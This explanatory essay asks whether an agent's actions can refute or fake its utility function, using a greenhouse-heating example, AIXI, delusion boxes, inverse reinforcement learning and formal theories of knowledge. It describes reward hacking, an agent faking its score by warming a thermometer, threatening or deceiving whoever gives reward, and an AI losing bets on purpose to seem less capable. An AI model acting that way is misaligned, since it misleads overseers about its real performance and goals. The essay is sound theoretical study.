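# Falsifiability of utility functions through an agent's own actions

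## Two meanings of falsifying a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome or course of events. An agent has a given utility function if it acts to maximize the expected value of that number, which is its average over the outcomes the agent thinks possible, weighted by their probability. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe the goals of a person or firm, and computer scientists use them to specify what a machine should pursue.

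An agent can falsify a utility function through its own actions in two senses. It can *refute* the claim that it has a certain utility function, as a scientist refutes a hypothesis, by making a choice that an agent with that function and the same beliefs and options would not make. It can also *fake* the function's value, much as a bookkeeper falsifies accounts to make a business look better than it is. The agent does this by raising the value it computes or receives without bringing about the function's target, which is the state of affairs that the value should measure.

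Utility in this sense need not involve pleasure or welfare. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of notes on decision theory, reserves the word for how much an agent wants an outcome, and leaves open whether agents want only what is good for them. A thermostat-like machine can therefore have a utility function even if nothing is good or bad for it.

### Actions, observations and beliefs

The usual model of an agent is a loop, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes in cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment responds with an observation. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history.

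Hutter models the agent and the environment as two computer programs that write to each other's input tapes, each with a working memory that the other cannot access. The agent can therefore act on the environment, but the environment cannot rewrite the agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) presents the same loop as a good theoretical model of agents that are separate from their environment in this way. The separate agent is the simplest place to start, but Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call the assumption of separation unrealistic and relax it in stages, first by letting the agent control its own inputs and then by letting the environment read and write the agent's code.

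An agent rarely knows which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior that assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible. It then rules out the environments that would have produced different observations. For example, an agent running a greenhouse might start with probability 0.6 for a working heater, 0.3 for a broken heater, and 0.1 for a thermometer stuck at 12 °C. It switches the heater on, and an hour later the thermometer still reads 12 °C. The agent rules out the working heater, and the other two possibilities keep their relative proportions, so their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The agent still can't tell whether the air is cold or the thermometer is stuck.

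Beliefs and utilities together yield a choice. Write h for the history, a for an action, o for an observation, u for the utility function and ρ for the agent's probabilities. Ring and Orseau then define the value v of an option as follows:

next action = the a for which v(ha) is highest

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

The agent values an action by multiplying the value of each history that could result from it by that history's probability, then adding up the products. The value of a history is its own utility plus the value of the best next action, which is calculated in the same way. The factor w sets how much each future step counts. For example, it might be 1 for the next hundred steps and 0 after that. Ring and Orseau's agents differ only in u and w.

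The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which Hutter proposed as a mathematical definition of artificial intelligence. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. These weights are AIXI's prior, and it takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under that prior, although AIXI does not collect the most reward in every environment. Hutter uses a pair of environments to show why no agent can. In each, the first action, 0 or 1, determines whether the agent receives full reward or none forever after, and the action that earns full reward in one environment earns none in the other.

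AIXI is incomputable, so its use is theoretical. Ring and Orseau, who pattern their agents on it, note that only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy. That guarantee is useful for inferring something about a utility function from a choice, because it rules out miscalculation, which may explain a real machine's odd behavior. An ideal agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, its options, its horizon and its utility function.

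### Reward and utility

In its original form, AIXI tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, where a reward is a number the agent receives as part of its observation. Hutter chose this arrangement because humans would eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and would want to dictate to it what is good and what is wrong. A reward comes from outside the agent, whereas a utility function is a rule that the agent itself applies to the history.

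Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* illustrates the problem with rewards using Bob, who pushes a button to reward the agent. A clever enough agent will work out that it can get rewards without furthering Bob's goals, by threatening him, deceiving him, or getting somebody else to sit at the button. If a box computes the reward and displays it on a screen, the agent may find a way to reprogram the box. Heinisch pictures AIXI as maximising the height of bars on such a screen, with no way to connect the bars to any pattern in the world.

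Heinisch's remedy is to replace the reward with a utility function over histories. This loses no generality, since Ring and Orseau obtain a reward-maximising agent by setting the utility of a history equal to the last reward in it. Heinisch calls the utility approach strictly harder, because whoever writes the function has to know in advance which patterns count as good and how to describe them, while a person handing out rewards can decide case by case. She calls it strictly safer for the same reasons. A commenter on her post doubted that the remedy was so easy, because a machine has only sensory data to tell real utility from apparent utility.

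*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) develops a version of AIXI with a general utility function in place of reward. It keeps the simplicity prior and assigns a utility to each whole history, including histories that break off. The utility function must be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future can change the total only a little. Otherwise, an optimal policy may not exist. In the paper's example, an agent can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it presses. Waiting one step longer always yields more (2/3 at step 3 rather than 1/2 at step 2), but never pressing yields nothing. Every policy is therefore worse than some other policy. With no best choice to compare with the agent's actual choice, there is no clear way to test the claim that the agent has this utility function.

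Utility functions also differ in what they refer to. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, preferences are a function of the world and need not depend only on what the agent observes, unlike in standard reinforcement learning.

### Refuting and faking in the greenhouse

The grower wants the air at 20 °C. Suppose utility is 1 at 20 °C and falls by 0.1 for every degree above or below, to a minimum of 0. The agent's utility function can score either the temperature of the air or the number on the thermometer. Both versions give the same utility as long as the thermometer works and nobody interferes with it.

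Now it is freezing outside, the heater is broken, and the air inside is at 12 °C. The agent knows all this. It has time for one action, and only the next hour counts.

| Action | Air | Thermometer | Utility, scoring the air | Utility, scoring the thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 12 °C | 12 °C | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Light a small stove | 17 °C | 17 °C | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Open the windows | 2 °C | 2 °C | 0 | 0 |
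| Warm the thermometer with a lamp | 12 °C | 20 °C | 0.2 | 1 |

If the agent opens the windows, it refutes the claim that it has either of these functions, because the action scores 0 on both and better actions were available. The refutation depends on the whole set-up, including the agent's beliefs that there is a frost outside and that opening the windows will gain it nothing. An agent that wanted warm air might well have opened them if it had believed that the day was mild, or if it had needed to let out fumes before it could light the stove in the following hour.

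An agent that scores the thermometer will choose the lamp, because it expects the lamp to give the full 1. The air stays at 12 °C and the plants are no better off, so the agent has faked its utility function, but it has not refuted it. It did what an agent with that function would do, and a grower's complaint would be about the function. Ring and Orseau make the same observation about shortcuts in general, noting that from the agent's side, it is just doing its job. In their example, designers want a robot to explore, so they reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot soon discovers that the best way to do both is to turn in circles.

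An agent that scores the air gets a utility of only 0.2 from the lamp, compared with 0.7 from the stove, so switching on the lamp refutes the hypothesis that the agent scores the air. Similarly, if an agent lights the stove when a lamp is available, it does not score the thermometer, because it would then get 0.3 less utility from the stove than from the lamp. An observer who knows the agent's beliefs and options can therefore learn from a single hour which function the agent does not have, even though the two versions agree on every ordinary day.

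An agent whose program scores the air temperature can still choose the lamp if it estimates that temperature straight from the thermometer. *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, an online post, describes two ways such an agent might decide. It can predict what its utility calculation will return after each action and pick the action with the highest result. In the greenhouse, the calculation will return 1 after the lamp and 0.7 after the stove, so the agent chooses the lamp. Or it can predict the state of the world after each action and apply its present utility calculation to that predicted state. The lamp then scores 0.2, and the agent lights the stove. The program contains the same utility function in both cases. An agent that decides in the first way fakes the function its designers wrote. The same action also refutes the claim that the agent has that function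 in the sense that matters for choice, because the agent is maximising a later output of its own program.

A commenter under *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* objected that a rational agent could never notice such an option, since it would have to infer that the action leads to both low and high utility. Another participant replied that the agent would be making two separate predictions, that the action leads to low utility and that the agent will later believe utility is high. This seems right, at least for the greenhouse, where the agent can predict without contradiction that the air will stay at 12 °C and that its program will output 20.

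A commenter on Heinisch's post raised a further objection, that changing from rewards to utility functions achieves nothing. The commenter argued that any machine people actually build selects its behaviour by the result of some internal computation and will always pursue that result. The two decision rules count against "always", because they use the same computation but lead to different choices. Under one rule, the agent aims at what the computation will return, while under the other it uses the computation to judge predicted states of the world. The second rule does require the agent to have a correct picture of lamps and thermometers, which it has to build from its observations.

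### A greenhouse agent that wants to know

The goal can be changed again so that the agent wants to know the air temperature and doesn't care whether it is warm or cold. Its success can then be measured by information gain, which is how far an observation moves the agent's probabilities, in bits. If the agent thinks 2, 12, 17 and 20 °C are equally likely, a reading from a sound thermometer tells it which is correct and provides 2 bits. With the lamp on, the thermometer reads 20 °C whatever the air temperature is. An agent that knows about the lamp learns nothing from this reading and its probabilities stay at a quarter each, so turning on the lamp now earns zero instead of the full score it earned before.

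The goal of gaining knowledge also looks hard to refute. Suppose the greenhouse controller is a knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility measures how much it learns about its environment. Opening the windows in a frost no longer counts against its goal, since it may be finding out how fast the greenhouse cools. Now suppose it covers its own thermometer to test whether it can act against its goal. It loses a reading but learns that it can do such a thing, and an agent seeking knowledge might have covered the thermometer for that reason. What it learns is a fact about itself, so the goal must cover more than the temperature, and the argument counts the agent as part of its environment.

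The claim about faking comes from Ring and Orseau, who compared four kinds of agent that can rewrite their own observations with an imagined device, the delusion box. They concluded that only the knowledge-seeking agent "behaves completely as expected". They support this with arguments, and with proofs only where they could give them, and they do not discuss deliberate attempts at refutation. Combined with the thermometer test, their conclusion gives a stronger claim, that seeking knowledge is the only non-trivial goal an agent can neither refute by a deliberate test nor fake. The word "non-trivial" is necessary because a utility function that gives the same number to everything can't be refuted or faked either. The stove, the windows and the lamp all score alike on it, so no choice the agent makes could count against it.

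## Trivial and non-trivial utility functions

Besides the constant function, several other utility functions cannot be refuted, cannot be faked, or both, for uninteresting reasons, and some of them look like real goals. A useful definition of "non-trivial" has to exclude all of these functions but include goals such as keeping a greenhouse warm.

### Functions the agent cannot change

The constant function is a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere, so *Inverse Optimization* (2021) lists this reward among the uninformative answers the method can return. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no single experiment can rule it out. Economists usually exclude such cases by assuming that people always want more of something.

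Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward function trivial if every policy has the same expected total reward. They note that the zero reward is only one example. Another is a function of something the agent can't affect. Suppose the greenhouse agent's utility is tomorrow's outdoor temperature. A mild day scores higher than a frosty one, so this function isn't constant. But the agent expects the same weather whether it lights the stove, opens the windows or switches on the lamp, so none of these choices could show that it doesn't care about the weather.

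Triviality of this kind depends on the agent's options and beliefs. An agent with no stove and no windows could not affect the air temperature inside the greenhouse either, so a utility function that depended only on that temperature would be trivial for it. If an agent wrongly believed that its stove could warm the whole valley, and it wanted mild weather, it would expect more utility from lighting the stove. It could therefore refute the claim that it wants mild weather by leaving the stove unlit. Skalse and Abate calculate expected rewards from how the environment actually works, but refutation depends on what the agent expects.

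A reward function can also be trivial while appearing to reward something. *Inverse Optimization* describes a way of altering rewards without changing which policies are optimal. Give each state s of the environment any number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which each step's reward counts less than that of the step before. If the original reward was zero, the new one varies from hour to hour but is still trivial, because almost everything in the total cancels:

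Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

For example, let Φ be the air temperature and γ be 0.9. The agent finds the greenhouse at 12 °C, warms it to 17 °C within the hour and keeps it there. It earns 0.9 × 17 − 12 = 3.3 for the first hour and 0.9 × 17 − 17 = −1.7 for every later hour. With discounting, the later hours add up to −15.3, for a total of −12. If the agent does nothing, it earns −1.2 every hour, which also comes to −12. Compared with doing nothing, the gain from warming the air is exactly offset by the later losses from keeping it warm. Someone who read the program and saw only the bonus for warming might think the agent's goal was to heat the greenhouse.

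The cancellation depends on an infinite horizon. If only the next hour counted, the stove would yield 3.3 and doing nothing would yield −1.2, so the same reward function would be non-trivial.

### Functions of actions or observations alone

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats the history as the most general definition of an outcome, because an agent has no other information about what happened. Some utility functions use only half of the history.

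A utility function can depend on the agent's actions alone, for example by giving 1 for every hour in which the agent presses the heater switch. The agent can easily refute this function by not pressing the switch. The agent can't fake a high value, because only pressing the switch raises it, and this is true even though the heater is broken. But the grower presumably wanted heat, and if the target is warm air, every press of the broken heater's switch is a fake. Over a longer period, even the function based on presses depends a little on the world, since an agent that has lost power can't press anything.

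A function of observations alone, such as the thermometer-scoring function, is similar. The agent can refute it, but if a high reading is all anyone wants, the lamp is the best way to get one. The lamp is a fake only if the grower wants the reading to represent the air temperature.

The usual definition of reward hacking also depends on somebody's purpose. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) define it as getting more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. They consider the problem difficult because designers must distinguish loopholes from creative solutions they would welcome. Their example of a welcome solution is Move 37, a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended.

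Leike and colleagues also reproduce an experiment with Atari games in which researchers trained a model to predict reward, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. During training, the agent's score according to the model rose while its actual game score plummeted. This counts as faking only because the researchers wanted a high game score, not just a high output from the model.

A function of the whole history can avoid some of these problems, but only if whoever writes it knows about the lamp. It could assign 1 to a reading of 20 °C after an hour with the lamp off, but only 0.2 to the same reading after the agent has switched the lamp on. A function of the readings alone must assign the same value to both.

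### Functions fitted to a policy

Histories contain so much detail that a utility function can fit any behaviour at all. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a simple construction. Take any policy, and let h be a history and a an action. Then define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, the maximum, and an agent that departs from it gets less. In the greenhouse, opening the windows during a frost refuted both temperature functions, but the same agent perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to opening the windows after that history and 0 to the stove, the lamp and doing nothing. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about observed behaviour, that an agent could always have a utility function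 that ranks the observed history above every other.

The construction needs a correction if the agent's actions can end the run. Suppose a policy switches the agent off in the first hour, but would leave it running in any later hour. The agent gets 1 and then nothing. If it stayed on, it would lose the first point but could get another in every later hour, so the policy doesn't maximise the total. To fix this, the function should give 1 only if every action so far agrees with the policy. Leike and colleagues' version already works like this, since it rewards the agent only if its whole history belongs to a chosen set. Policies that choose at random are easier to handle. If a policy chooses between the stove and the windows by coin toss, the fitted function can give 1 to both actions. The policy is then optimal, although always choosing the stove would be equally good.

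Shah considers whether this leaves the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem without content. Under the theorem, an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. Shah replies that the construction starts from a known policy that leads to a definite history, whereas most of the axioms concern probabilities. Without chance, they require only transitive preferences, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. An observer who sees the agent choose one history can always satisfy this requirement by ranking that history above the others.

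An agent might pay to exchange a stove for a lamp, then the lamp for a heater, and then the heater for the original stove. No fixed ranking of the three objects explains these purchases. A ranking of histories can explain them because it counts every situation as unique, so having the stove after three exchanges is different from having had it all along.

Restricting what a utility function can depend on makes the claim that an agent has one less trivial. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that reward functions that depend on the current state instead of the full history can't express some tasks. For example, suppose a policy alternates each hour between lighting the stove and opening the windows, although the state stays the same. If both actions are optimal in that state, lighting the stove every time is optimal too. A reward that depends only on the state and the action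 therefore can't make the alternating policy the only optimal one, but a reward that depends on the history can.

### Fitting before and after the choice

A utility function fitted to everything an agent does explains very little. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, gives the example of a robot that just twitches. The robot perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its twitching and 0 to any others, and one can construct a similar function for every other object in the universe. Knowing that such a function exists doesn't help anyone predict the next twitch. The reply compares this kind of explanation to saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

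However, the fitted function is not trivial. If an observer writes it down before the agent acts, it is among the easiest functions to refute, because any departure from the policy counts against it. The observer can avoid refutation only by waiting for the agent's choice and then fitting a new function. Each new function is a different claim, and the choice could not have refuted it because the observer fitted the function to that choice.

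One could require more of a real goal than that it be stated in advance. The reply to Shah proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as a maximiser of expected utility. The robot fails this test because a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" is shorter than one that simulates the world and compares the consequences of different twitches. In the reply's informal version, a system seems goal-directed to a person if modelling it that way is the best way for that person to predict it. A commenter objected that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that they have goals.

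Requiring the function to be stated in advance avoids this dependence on who is predicting, but it also allows arbitrary lists of histories and actions that nobody would call a goal. That seems acceptable here, because the question is whether an agent's choices can count against a function, and they can count against an arbitrary list.

### Some function for every policy, or one function for all

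The fitted function shows that every policy maximises some utility function. This is easy to confuse with the claim that all policies maximise the same utility function, which does not follow, just as everyone having a date of birth does not mean that everyone was born on the same date.

A single utility function can fit every policy only if the agent's choices make no difference to its expected utility. To prove this, let V(π) be the expected utility of policy π, given the agent's beliefs. If every policy maximises V, then for any two policies π and σ, V(π) ≥ V(σ) and V(σ) ≥ V(π), so V(π) = V(σ).

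1. Since π maximises V, V(π) ≥ V(σ).
2. Since σ maximises V, V(σ) ≥ V(π).
3. Therefore V(π) = V(σ).

Since π and σ could be any two policies, all policies have the same expected utility. The converse also holds, because if all policies have the same expected utility, each is a maximum. The functions that fit every policy are therefore exactly those that are trivial in Skalse and Abate's sense, with the agent's beliefs in place of the real environment.

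Any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories, so no choice can refute the claim that an agent has one. But the fitted function differs from one policy to the next, so a choice can refute the claim that the agent has a particular function, whenever the agent expects more utility under that function from one option than from another. Confusing these two claims can make utility functions in general look unfalsifiable.

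### A working definition

The cases above suggest one condition for each meaning of "falsify". Both are proposals made here and do not come from the literature.

An agent's actions can refute a utility function when the observer states the function before the agent chooses and the agent could face at least one situation in which it expects different utilities from two of its options.

The condition for faking is that the agent's actions can change the value it computes or receives, and that someone can say what this value should measure without referring to the value itself.

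A utility function is non-trivial if it meets both conditions. The refutation condition guarantees that some choice would refute the function, namely choosing the option with the lower expected utility. The faking condition ensures that there is something to fake, but the agent may still be unable to fake it, in which case the reason is worth knowing.

| Utility function | Refutation condition | Faking condition |
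|---|---|---|
| Air temperature, estimated from the thermometer | Met: 0.7 for the stove, 0.2 for the lamp | Met: the lamp changes the estimate, and the target is warm air |
| Constant, or a reward that cancels to a constant | Not met | Not met: the total can't change |
| Temperature outdoors | Not met | Met if the agent relies on an outdoor thermometer it can reach |
| Presses of the heater switch | Met: the agent can leave it alone | Not met, unless warm air is the target |
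| Thermometer reading | Met: 1 for the lamp, 0.7 for the stove | Not met, unless warm air is the target |
| Fitted to a policy before the choice | Met: any departure scores lower | Not met, unless the policy should serve some further purpose |
| Fitted to a policy after the choice | Not met | Not met: the value is always 1 |

An agent that judges its options by the actual outdoor temperature has no reason either to warm the outdoor thermometer or to avoid warming it. If it warms the thermometer, its estimate of the temperature will rise while the actual temperature stays the same. If the agent instead tries to maximise that estimate, its choices reveal a different utility function, which assigns a higher value to warming the thermometer and which the agent can refute.

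Functions that meet the faking condition are rarely immune to faking. A pair of reward functions is unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected total of one while lowering that of the other. Skalse and Abate report a theorem, from earlier work by Skalse and others, that in such a pair either the two functions rank all policies in the same order or at least one of them is trivial. If one function is the value the agent receives and the other is the target, an agent that can affect both can therefore raise the value at the target's expense unless the two rank all policies in the same order.

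This requirement also covers policies that choose at random, which makes it stricter. Suppose the agent can use the greenhouse heater, use the lamp or do nothing, and the heater works, bringing both the air and the thermometer to 20 °C. The value and the target are both 1 for the heater and both 0.2 for doing nothing, while the lamp has a value of 1 and a target of 0.2. No switch between these three options both raises the value and lowers the target. But if the agent tosses a coin between the heater and doing nothing, the value and the target both average 0.6, so switching from the coin toss to the lamp raises the value to 1 and lowers the target to 0.2.

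The theorem's exception for trivial functions also covers some cases that count as faking here. An agent that warms an outdoor thermometer doesn't lower the temperature outdoors, so the pair of reading and temperature may count as unhackable, even though the agent has raised the reading without making it warmer outdoors.

Leike and colleagues give an example of a non-trivial function that is impossible to fake. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends and avoids faults such as harmful side effects or interference with its off switch. If H isn't empty, they argue, a reward function that gives reward only for histories in H will make every optimal policy stay within it. The value and the target then agree on every history. Knowledge therefore can't be the only non-trivial goal that is safe from faking, at least if we include goals that exist only in theory.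 Leike and colleagues acknowledge that using such a function would require a reward model that can represent it, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly. Their example doesn't disprove the combined claim about knowledge, however, because an agent can refute this function by leaving H when it could have stayed within it.

The goal of gaining knowledge also meets the refutation condition. In the greenhouse, an agent that spoils the thermometer reading with the lamp, and expects to learn nothing else by doing so, refutes the claim that it seeks knowledge. If a deliberate test cannot refute this goal, it must be because an agent that tries to make such a choice always expects to learn enough from the attempt.

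## Formal accounts of knowledge and action

Suppose the greenhouse agent doesn't know how cold the air is. It runs a heater with a thermostat for an hour, and afterwards it is certain, correctly, that the air is at 20 °C, but it has not found out how cold the air was before. The definition of knowledge determines whether the agent has gained any, and whether an agent can refute or fake the goal of gaining it.

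### Knowledge as ruling out worlds

Epistemic logic, the logic of what agents know and believe, starts from a set of possible worlds. It divides them into cells, so that the agent cannot tell apart two worlds in the same cell. If C(w) is the cell that contains the actual world w, then:

the agent knows E in w if and only if E is true in every world in C(w)

Suppose the air is at either 12 or 20 °C, and somebody may have left the lamp on. The thermometer can read 12 °C in only one possible world, where the air is cold and the lamp is off, so an agent that sees this reading knows that the air is at 12 °C. The thermometer can read 20 °C in the other three worlds, including the one where the air is cold and the lamp is on. An agent that sees 20 °C therefore doesn't know that the air is at 20 °C, even if it is.

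The actual world is always in its own cell, so whatever an agent knows is true, but its beliefs can be false. If the agent thinks that people rarely leave lamps on, it may see 20 °C and wrongly believe that the air is warm. Ahrenbach (2024) sets out the standard axioms for knowledge and belief in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. The axioms for knowledge include "if the agent knows φ, then φ". The axioms for belief replace this with the weaker requirement that beliefs must not contradict each other.

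Under this definition, nothing the agent does can make it know that the air is at 20 °C while the air is at 12 °C. It might still fake its own estimate of what it knows, if it could believe that it knew something it did not. A system by Kraus and Lehmann, which Ahrenbach reviews, excludes this too:

1. Suppose the agent does not know E.
2. Then it knows that it does not know E, by an axiom called negative introspection.
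3. It therefore believes that it does not know E, because knowledge entails belief.
4. It therefore does not believe that it knows E, because its beliefs are consistent.

Ahrenbach calls negative introspection clearly invalid for humans, and it seems just as doubtful for a greenhouse controller. The agent in this model is safe from faking partly because the axioms guarantee that whenever it does not know something, it knows that it does not.

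The agent can still refute the goal, for example by not reading a working thermometer when it has no other way to find out the temperature. But this definition does not count evidence that makes a world less likely without ruling it out.

### Knowledge as a change in probabilities

Bayesian learning gives credit for such evidence. Suppose a coin has either a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of landing heads, and the agent thinks the two hypotheses equally likely. It tosses the coin once and sees heads. The probability of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and that of the second falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The information gain from an observation o is:

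gain(o) = Σ_H P(H | o) · log₂ [P(H | o) / P(H)]

For heads, this is 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits. Tails gives the same result with the hypotheses swapped, so the agent expects to gain 0.531 bits from the toss.

Entropy gives the same answer. The entropy of a set of probabilities, −Σ p · log₂ p, measures how uncertain the agent is. It falls from 1 bit before the toss to 0.469 bits after it, a drop of 0.531 bits.

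The two calculations always agree on average, but they can differ for a single observation. Suppose the agent tosses the coin again after seeing heads. Heads has a probability of 0.82 and would raise the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.988. Tails has a probability of 0.18 and would return both hypotheses to 0.5. Both calculations give an expected gain of 0.211 bits from this second toss, less than from the first. But if the coin lands tails, the information gain is 0.737 bits, while the entropy rises by 0.531 bits. An agent that tried to reduce its entropy would count this result as a loss.

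No number of tosses will completely rule out either hypothesis. An agent that only wants to know for certain which coin it has therefore has no reason to toss it, and can decline a free toss without refuting the claim that it has this goal. If an agent is supposed to maximise information gain, declining would refute that claim, since the agent would get 0 bits instead of an expected 0.531.

An agent can gain information without getting closer to the truth. If the coin favours tails but lands heads, the agent gains 0.531 bits and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the wrong hypothesis. Further tosses would probably correct the mistake, but an agent rewarded for each bit has already received its reward for the first toss.

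### Maps, rocks and cameras

The expected information gain from an observation is the mutual information between the observation and the hypotheses. One can measure mutual information between any two things, including an object's internal state and its surroundings, without assuming that the object has beliefs. This suggests a physical definition of knowledge as a match between a map and the territory it represents.

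Alex Flint tried several versions of this idea in a series of posts and rejected all of them. Shah summarised the objections in a comment on the first post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021). If knowledge is a direct resemblance between map and territory, then a map stored in a computer doesn't count, because a row of zeros and ones looks nothing like a coastline. If knowledge is mutual information, a rock has a great deal of knowledge, because the light that falls on it alters its electrons. Counting only digital states excludes the rock, but a video camera that never stops recording would then have far more knowledge than a person, who is much better at building models and acting on them.

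If the greenhouse agent's utility were the mutual information between its memory and the greenhouse, the agent could fake knowledge by filling its memory with camera video that it never analysed. Its utility would rise, but it would be no better at estimating the temperature.

Flint next tried to define knowledge by its effect on action. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* describes a test with two go-karts. One uses a camera to plan its turns, while the other drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course. Just as each go-kart enters a right turn, the test replaces the turn with a left one. The first go-kart does worse than if it had approached a left turn from the start, because it has already committed to turning right. The second performs the same either way. By this test, the first go-kart has accumulated knowledge of the track and the second has not, even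 if the second carries a recorder full of sensor data.

The test fails for a ship that sinks after its crew has drawn an accurate map of a coast but before anybody uses it. Nobody's performance depended on the map, yet Flint finds it strange to deny that the crew was accumulating knowledge.

A commenter on the opening post suggested inferring what an agent knows from the bets it would accept. Flint agreed that this is a good measure where it is available, but objected that an AI system could lose money on purpose to appear less intelligent. The same problem arises in refuting a utility function, because the refutation depends on the agent's beliefs, and an observer can infer those from the agent's choices only by assuming something about its goals.

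### Knowledge as a set of available policies

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, has proposed a definition that depends on what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. Here a policy gives an action for every possible environment, rather than for every history. Suppose the fact in question has the value φ(e) in environment e, and choose an available policy c(f) for each possible value f. The combined policy p follows whichever of these policies matches the true value:

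p(e) = c(φ(e))(e)

An agent knows whether a fact holds if, for any two policies available to it, it can also follow one when the fact holds and the other when it doesn't. For example, suppose an agent can always light a stove or never light it. If it knows whether the greenhouse is cold, it can also light the stove only when the greenhouse is cold, or only when the greenhouse is not cold.

This handles the sunken ship better than Flint's test does. The crew knew the coast if they could have steered by the map, even though they never did. The account depends heavily on what "could" means, and Garrabrant admits to being confused about that.

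The definition is close to the partition model. A commenter under *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* suggests treating a lack of information as a constraint, so that an agent must take the same action in any two worlds it can't tell apart. Suppose this is the only constraint and the agent has at least two actions. If a fact has the same value throughout each cell of indistinguishable worlds, a policy that depends only on that fact gives one action per cell, so the constraint allows it. If the fact varies within a cell, taking one action for one of those values and a different action for the others would break the constraint. The agent therefore knows the same facts under both definitions.

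With other sets of policies, the definition gives odd results. An agent with only one available policy knows every fact, because it can combine that policy only with itself. If the greenhouse agent wanted knowledge in this sense, it could come to know every fact by welding its switches in place. Doing so would be its best move, so the act could not refute the claim that it has this goal, even though it seems to work against the goal. A commenter on Garrabrant's proposal suggested also requiring that, for any two values of the fact, at least one available policy take different actions in some pair of environments with those values. The welded agent then knows nothing, because it does the same thing in every environment.

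The added condition does not fix another problem, which follows from one of Garrabrant's own examples. Suppose the agent has time to read either the indoor or the outdoor thermometer before it acts, but not both. It can follow a policy of lighting the stove exactly when it is cold indoors, or exactly when it is cold outdoors, but not exactly when it is cold in both places. To choose between policies based on the indoor temperature, when one of those policies depends on the outdoor temperature, it would have to read both thermometers. By the definition, then, it doesn't know the indoor temperature. An agent with only an indoor thermometer has fewer options but does know the indoor temperature, so the first agent could gain this knowledge by destroying its outdoor thermometer.

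Garrabrant's definition also implies that an agent able to choose either a or b in any environment cannot know which action it takes. If it knew, it could follow a policy of taking b whenever it takes a, and a whenever it doesn't, but no agent can follow this policy.

Statements about oneself can also lead to a contradiction in the standard logic of knowledge. Ahrenbach considers agents that can reason about sentences such as "if I know this sentence, then φ". Löb's theorem implies that if such an agent knows "if I know φ, then φ", it also knows φ. But the usual axioms say that knowledge is always true and let the agent know this about every φ, so it would have to know every statement, including false ones. Excluding self-referential sentences avoids the contradiction, but Ahrenbach thinks this makes the logic unsuitable for humans or similar agents. The problem need not arise for an agent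 that only reasons about air temperatures, but it matters more for one that deliberately tests its own goals, because such an agent has to reason about what it knows and will do.

### Three ways to describe an action

In the loop between agent and environment, an action is just the agent's next entry in the history. Lighting the stove and switching on the lamp are different outputs, and the difference in their effects appears only in the observations the agent predicts afterwards.

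A causal model represents those effects directly. It consists of variables and equations that determine the value of each variable from the others. In the greenhouse, two equations are enough:

air = 17 if the stove is lit, and 12 otherwise

thermometer = 20 if the lamp is on, and the air temperature otherwise

In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) define an action as an intervention together with a set of variables to observe. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value. Lighting the stove changes the air, which in turn changes the thermometer, while switching on the lamp changes only the thermometer. The agent could also jam the thermometer's needle at 20, which would replace the thermometer's equation with "thermometer = 20".

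The agent updates its probabilities for causal models the same way it updates those for environments. As with the lamp, if it jams the needle at 20 and then reads 20, it learns nothing about which model is correct, because every model gives that reading a probability of 1.

An agent can also fail to learn because it always takes the same action. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises every morning, as the tribe predicted, so its false belief survives. The researchers contrast this with a governor in colonial India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. People start breeding cobras for the money, and some of the snakes escape. The governor sees more cobras than before, which he cannot explain with his model, so he has to revise it.

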